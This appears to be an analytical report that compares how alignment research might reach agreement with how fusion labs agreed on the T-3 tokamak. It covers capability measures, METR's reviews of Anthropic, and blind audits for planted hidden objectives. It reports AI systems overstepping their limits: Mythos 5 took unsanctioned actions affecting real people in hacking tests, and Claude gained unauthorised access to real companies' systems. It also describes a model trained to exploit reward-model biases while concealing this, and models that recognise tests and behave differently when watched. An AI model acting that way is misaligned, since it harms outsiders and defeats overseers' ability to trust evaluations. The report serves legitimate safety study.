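Supporters of neurons and of autoencoders both want to catch harmful text, so practical tests give them some common ground. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally caught it better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

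These researchers can inspect every number in an open model and they measure prediction error in the same way, so they have much more in common than Kuhn's electricians did. inneratom-ai extended Goodfire's test to other models in less than three weeks. Their exemplars, however, are less secure. Many researchers first learned about superposition from a circuit in which the concept of a car seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with a colleague in 2019, now thinks they misread it and knows of no second published example. Small artificial models also supported superposition, so the second wave did not depend on this circuit alone. Still, the circuit helped shape several years of research without being independently repeated, whereas Princeton repeated the T-3 result within two years.

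## What alignment would need in order to settle on a shared approach

Five conditions helped fusion laboratories agree about T-3 in 1969 and 1970. The table compares them with alignment research in December 2026.

| Condition | Fusion | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity all sides accept as success | Temperature, density and confinement time | None |
| A large gap between the best result and the rest | T-3 kept its energy 20 to 40 times longer than Model C | None that rival schools accept |
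| An instrument the claimant does not control | Culham's laser | Outside testers, who often rely on the developer's data |
| Access to the claimant's machine | The British team opened T-3's ring | Improving, but developers can withhold evidence |
| A result others can reproduce cheaply | Princeton's conversion cost less than $1 million | Possible on open models, but not on private ones |

### The dispute over a yardstick for capability

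Fusion physicists agreed on what a good plasma was, even though they disagreed about machines. AI laboratories haven't yet agreed on how to measure even capability (how well a system can perform tasks), which ought to be easier to measure than alignment.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is

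L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss, L, of 0.69. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wanted laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as admitting that the figures help OpenAI's competitors, but saying that he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

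OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The measure is worth having because it can reveal a change like this.

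Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A laboratory can change its loss by changing its training recipe or the test format. And a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of Kaplan's figures, which use a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

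| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of these four models by loss but only third best by the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Nobody can directly compare Anthropic's losses with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Fusion had a milder version of this problem in the 1960s, when some groups reported how long particles stayed in a machine and others reported how long energy did.

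The index has its own weakness. It is Anthropic's version of one by the research group Epoch AI, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it places models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, a model of capability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is a constant. If a = 1, a model 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 per cent and a model 5 units above it scores 99.3 per cent, a difference of about one question in a hundred. Once models are that good, the benchmark can hardly rank them, and evaluators need harder questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI agents, ran into this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what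 the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Kaplan would track several things, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is sensible, but less convenient than tracking a single number.

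### Why a capability score is not an alignment score

Even if the two companies agreed on how to measure capability, they would still have no measure of alignment, which concerns what a system tries to do rather than what it can do. Two models could solve the same problems but differ in whether they follow their developer's intentions when nobody is checking.

Alignment is also harder to demonstrate than capability. Solving a hard problem without cheating shows that a model can solve it, but behaving well in a test doesn't show that a model would behave well elsewhere, because a misaligned model that knows what the testers want can also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes a certain test. If a misaligned model would pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 0.5/(0.5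 + 0.15), or 77 per cent. If a more capable misaligned model would pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 51 per cent. So the same behavioural test can lose most of its value as models become more capable.

Alignment may not be a single quantity. METR (2026) plots incidents of AI misbehaviour on two axes, overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted) and deceptiveness. An agent that openly breaks out of its test environment scores high on overreach, and one that quietly lies about a small mistake scores high on deceptiveness. Nobody has a rule for how much overreach equals a given amount of deceptiveness, whereas Lawson's criterion gave fusion researchers such a rule for density and confinement time.

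Particular failures are easier to agree about. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An optimist and a pessimist about alignment could both accept that a method which lowered this rate had improved something, but they would still disagree about whether it had made a superintelligence any safer.

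### How large a gap researchers could see

T-3's lead over Model C was so large that arguments about the Bohm formula could not remove it. An alignment method could in principle have as large a lead on a common failure. A failure in nine of 43 runs is a rate of 21 per cent, so a method that cut the rate to 1 per cent would make the failure about 20 times rarer.

Showing this would be cheap. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in N independent runs is

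(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN),

which drops below 5 per cent once pN reaches 3. Three hundred clean runs are therefore enough to rule out a rate above 1 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean runs, and the runs would have to resemble the situations that people worry about.

Rare failures are difficult to study. After Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found four incidents, all already known (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the method). Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so 4 in 481 million isn't a failure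 rate. But if dangerous failures are this rare, a much better alignment method may have the same record as an ordinary one for years.

### What METR was given

METR has come closest to doing for AI what Culham did for T-3. It started with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Most of METR's earlier work was on capabilities and monitoring. In November 2025, METR (2025) still listed alignment safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, as work it aimed to start the following year.

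METR's two investigations of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 differed greatly in access. The October one concerned misalignment. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page assessment of its models up to July, in which it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if such misalignment existed. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

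Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

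Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but made no redactions. METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to the company's comments. But METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but it could not take its own measurements, as the British team did when it brought a laser to T-3.

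According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for the November investigation, with a combined effort of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. It interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The investigation measured capability rather than alignment, since it asked how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI doing the research.

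METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from the capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

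The public cannot check most of this. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

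The investigation still made a difference. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress.

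### How this compares with Culham

Culham's laser and the Soviet magnetic loop shared almost no sources of error, and the British did not need Soviet readings to calibrate the laser. By contrast, METR's figure of 1.9 came from Anthropic's version of the index and Anthropic's data on its own models, so a mistake in those data would have carried over into METR's answer. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or whether its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

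Readers also have to take more on trust in alignment than they did in fusion. Peacock and colleagues could publish the temperatures they measured, and Princeton could build its own machine if it didn't believe them. Someone who doubts METR's estimate can't see the best evidence for it or recreate Anthropic to test it independently.

People disagree about how much METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a building that also hosts laboratory staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Several companies have also given METR access and free use of their models. Culham was more independent because it belonged to another government and had mostly backed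 a rival type of machine. But METR publicly called Anthropic's case inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Outside access can help before the outsiders find anything. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that its own search had missed.

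### Looking for a planted objective

Evaluators can't easily show that their methods would find a hidden goal in a real model, because nobody knows which models have one. In a blind auditing experiment, one group plants a goal in a model and other groups try to find it. The planted goal serves as the substitute signal in the kind of calibration that Franklin recommended as a way out of the experimenters' regress.

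Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran the best-known version, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of separate habits.

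Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then had up to three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, like an ordinary customer, and did not find it. This difference supports giving investigators more access, but it could partly be luck, since only one team had restricted access. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, which would produce that result about 5 per cent of the time.

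This experiment is the nearest thing alignment has to Princeton's copy of T-3, because other people can repeat it. Researchers have rebuilt the model with the planted objective on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic also had AI agents look for the objective in the original model. A single agent found it in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

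Auditors also need to know how often they would flag a model that has no hidden objective. Suppose that one model in 20 has a hidden objective, that an audit finds it 75 per cent of the time, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. An alarm raises it to only 28 per cent, so most alarms would be false. To measure the false alarm rate, organisers would have to include models with no planted objective.

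A perfect score would still leave Weber's objection to calibration unanswered, because a goal that researchers teach through documents may leave traces in the training data that an accidental goal would not. Organisers can partly address this by planting goals in many different ways and checking whether the same methods keep working. Success across many ways of planting would be good evidence for the methods, but not proof that they could find a kind of goal nobody has thought to plant.

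### When the model can recognise the test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, whereas a plasma behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. This report has so far treated the two as alike. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined this ability using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. In effect, when given one transcript of each kind, the best model picked out the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now old, and in its August assessment Anthropic listed the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

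The effect on test results can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real situations, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will then observe a rate of

p(1 − r).

One thousand clean tests can rule out an observed rate above 0.3 per cent, and therefore a real rate above 0.3/(1 − r) per cent.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest real rate consistent with 1,000 clean tests |
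|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| All | No limit |

Two behavioural tests share their main source of error. Running more tests of the same kind helps little if r, from the earlier calculation about T-3's second instrument, is close to 1.

A model may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested, which can make it look more dangerous than it is. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic's test partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Claude may have gone further than it would have if it had known the systems were real.

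The best response to this problem is evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Researchers can read a model's internal activity with probes, as in the neuron work, or search its training data, which the model cannot alter afterwards, as the auditing teams did. Developers can also examine records of real use, which involve no test for the model to recognise. None of these methods gives evidence as clear as the laser scattering measurements on T-3. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and nobody has a confirmed example of a model hiding a dangerous goal over a long period. But the errors of these methods overlap much less with those of behavioural tests, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than another thousand passed tests.

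### Stronger systems and failures nobody can try

Fusion physicists also had to extrapolate. PLT's confinement time disappointed its designers, but Princeton learned from the shortfall and went on to build TFTR. If a method for aligning one model fails on a much more capable one, though, the developers may not notice the failure, or may be unable to correct it.

Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment, and METR's October conclusion has a similar weakness. METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. That reason will no longer apply once the models improve enough, which will take half as long if Anthropic is improving them twice as fast as before.

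Developers could avoid a large jump in capability by building each model a little stronger than the last and checking whether their methods still work, much as Princeton went from PLT to TFTR. This should work as long as problems appear gradually and developers finish the checks before the next model arrives. It would not detect a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to gain from behaving badly, because its record up to that point would look the same as an aligned model's.

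Some failures are also too dangerous to produce on purpose. Nobody can let an AI system try to seize control of a power grid to see whether it would succeed, and even moderate tests can do harm. AISI deliberately turned on internet access for its exercise with Mythos 5 and ran the model without the usual safeguards against hacking. The nine bad runs affected outsiders. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

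Testers can get around part of this by testing the safeguards instead of the model, with people playing the part of a hostile AI. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, one on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and one on OpenAI's. Each lasted three weeks and uncovered new vulnerabilities. Optimists and pessimists can both accept a successful attack as evidence, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what models want. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a future model might find a weakness that a person missed in three weeks.

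### Whether early agreement would help

The main reason to agree early is that developers will need common measures before dangerous models exist if they are to slow down together, which both Pachocki and Kaplan want to make possible. Agreement would also let small laboratories build on one another's results, as tokamak groups did.

The usual case against settling on one approach comes from models like Kitcher's and Zollman's, in which a community that converges too soon may abandon the better option. But in those models the community succeeds if any one method works. With advanced AI, a bad failure in one widely used system may be enough to cause a disaster, and variety could then increase the risk. Suppose each alignment method has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, independently of the others, and any system relying on an unsound method causes a disaster. If five laboratories all use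 the same method, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If they use two methods among them, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and with five methods it is 41 per cent.

This applies to the methods that laboratories rely on in use, but the calculation gives a different result for the methods they study. Having a second method in reserve raises the chance of having a sound one from 90 to 99 per cent if a test can reliably expose an unsound method beforehand. The reserve is useless if the test passes everything, because nobody would know when to switch to it. Research on several methods is therefore valuable only to the extent that somebody can tell good ones from bad ones, which is where alignment is weakest.

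It would therefore make sense to agree on ways of measuring before agreeing on a method. Agreeing now that preference training is enough would be a mistake, since METR's reviewers put more weight on the models' limited capabilities than on their training. Agreeing on a measure is also risky, because laboratories will work to improve whatever number they have agreed on. Kaplan, for example, worries that a limit on loss would drive development into reinforcement learning. Using several measures and replacing them when they stop being informative reduces this risk but leads to more argument.

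Auditing experiments are a good candidate for early agreement. A group that trusts interpretability and a group that trusts behavioural tests can both look for the same planted objective without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous. An outside body such as AISI could plant the objectives so that no competing group designs its own test.
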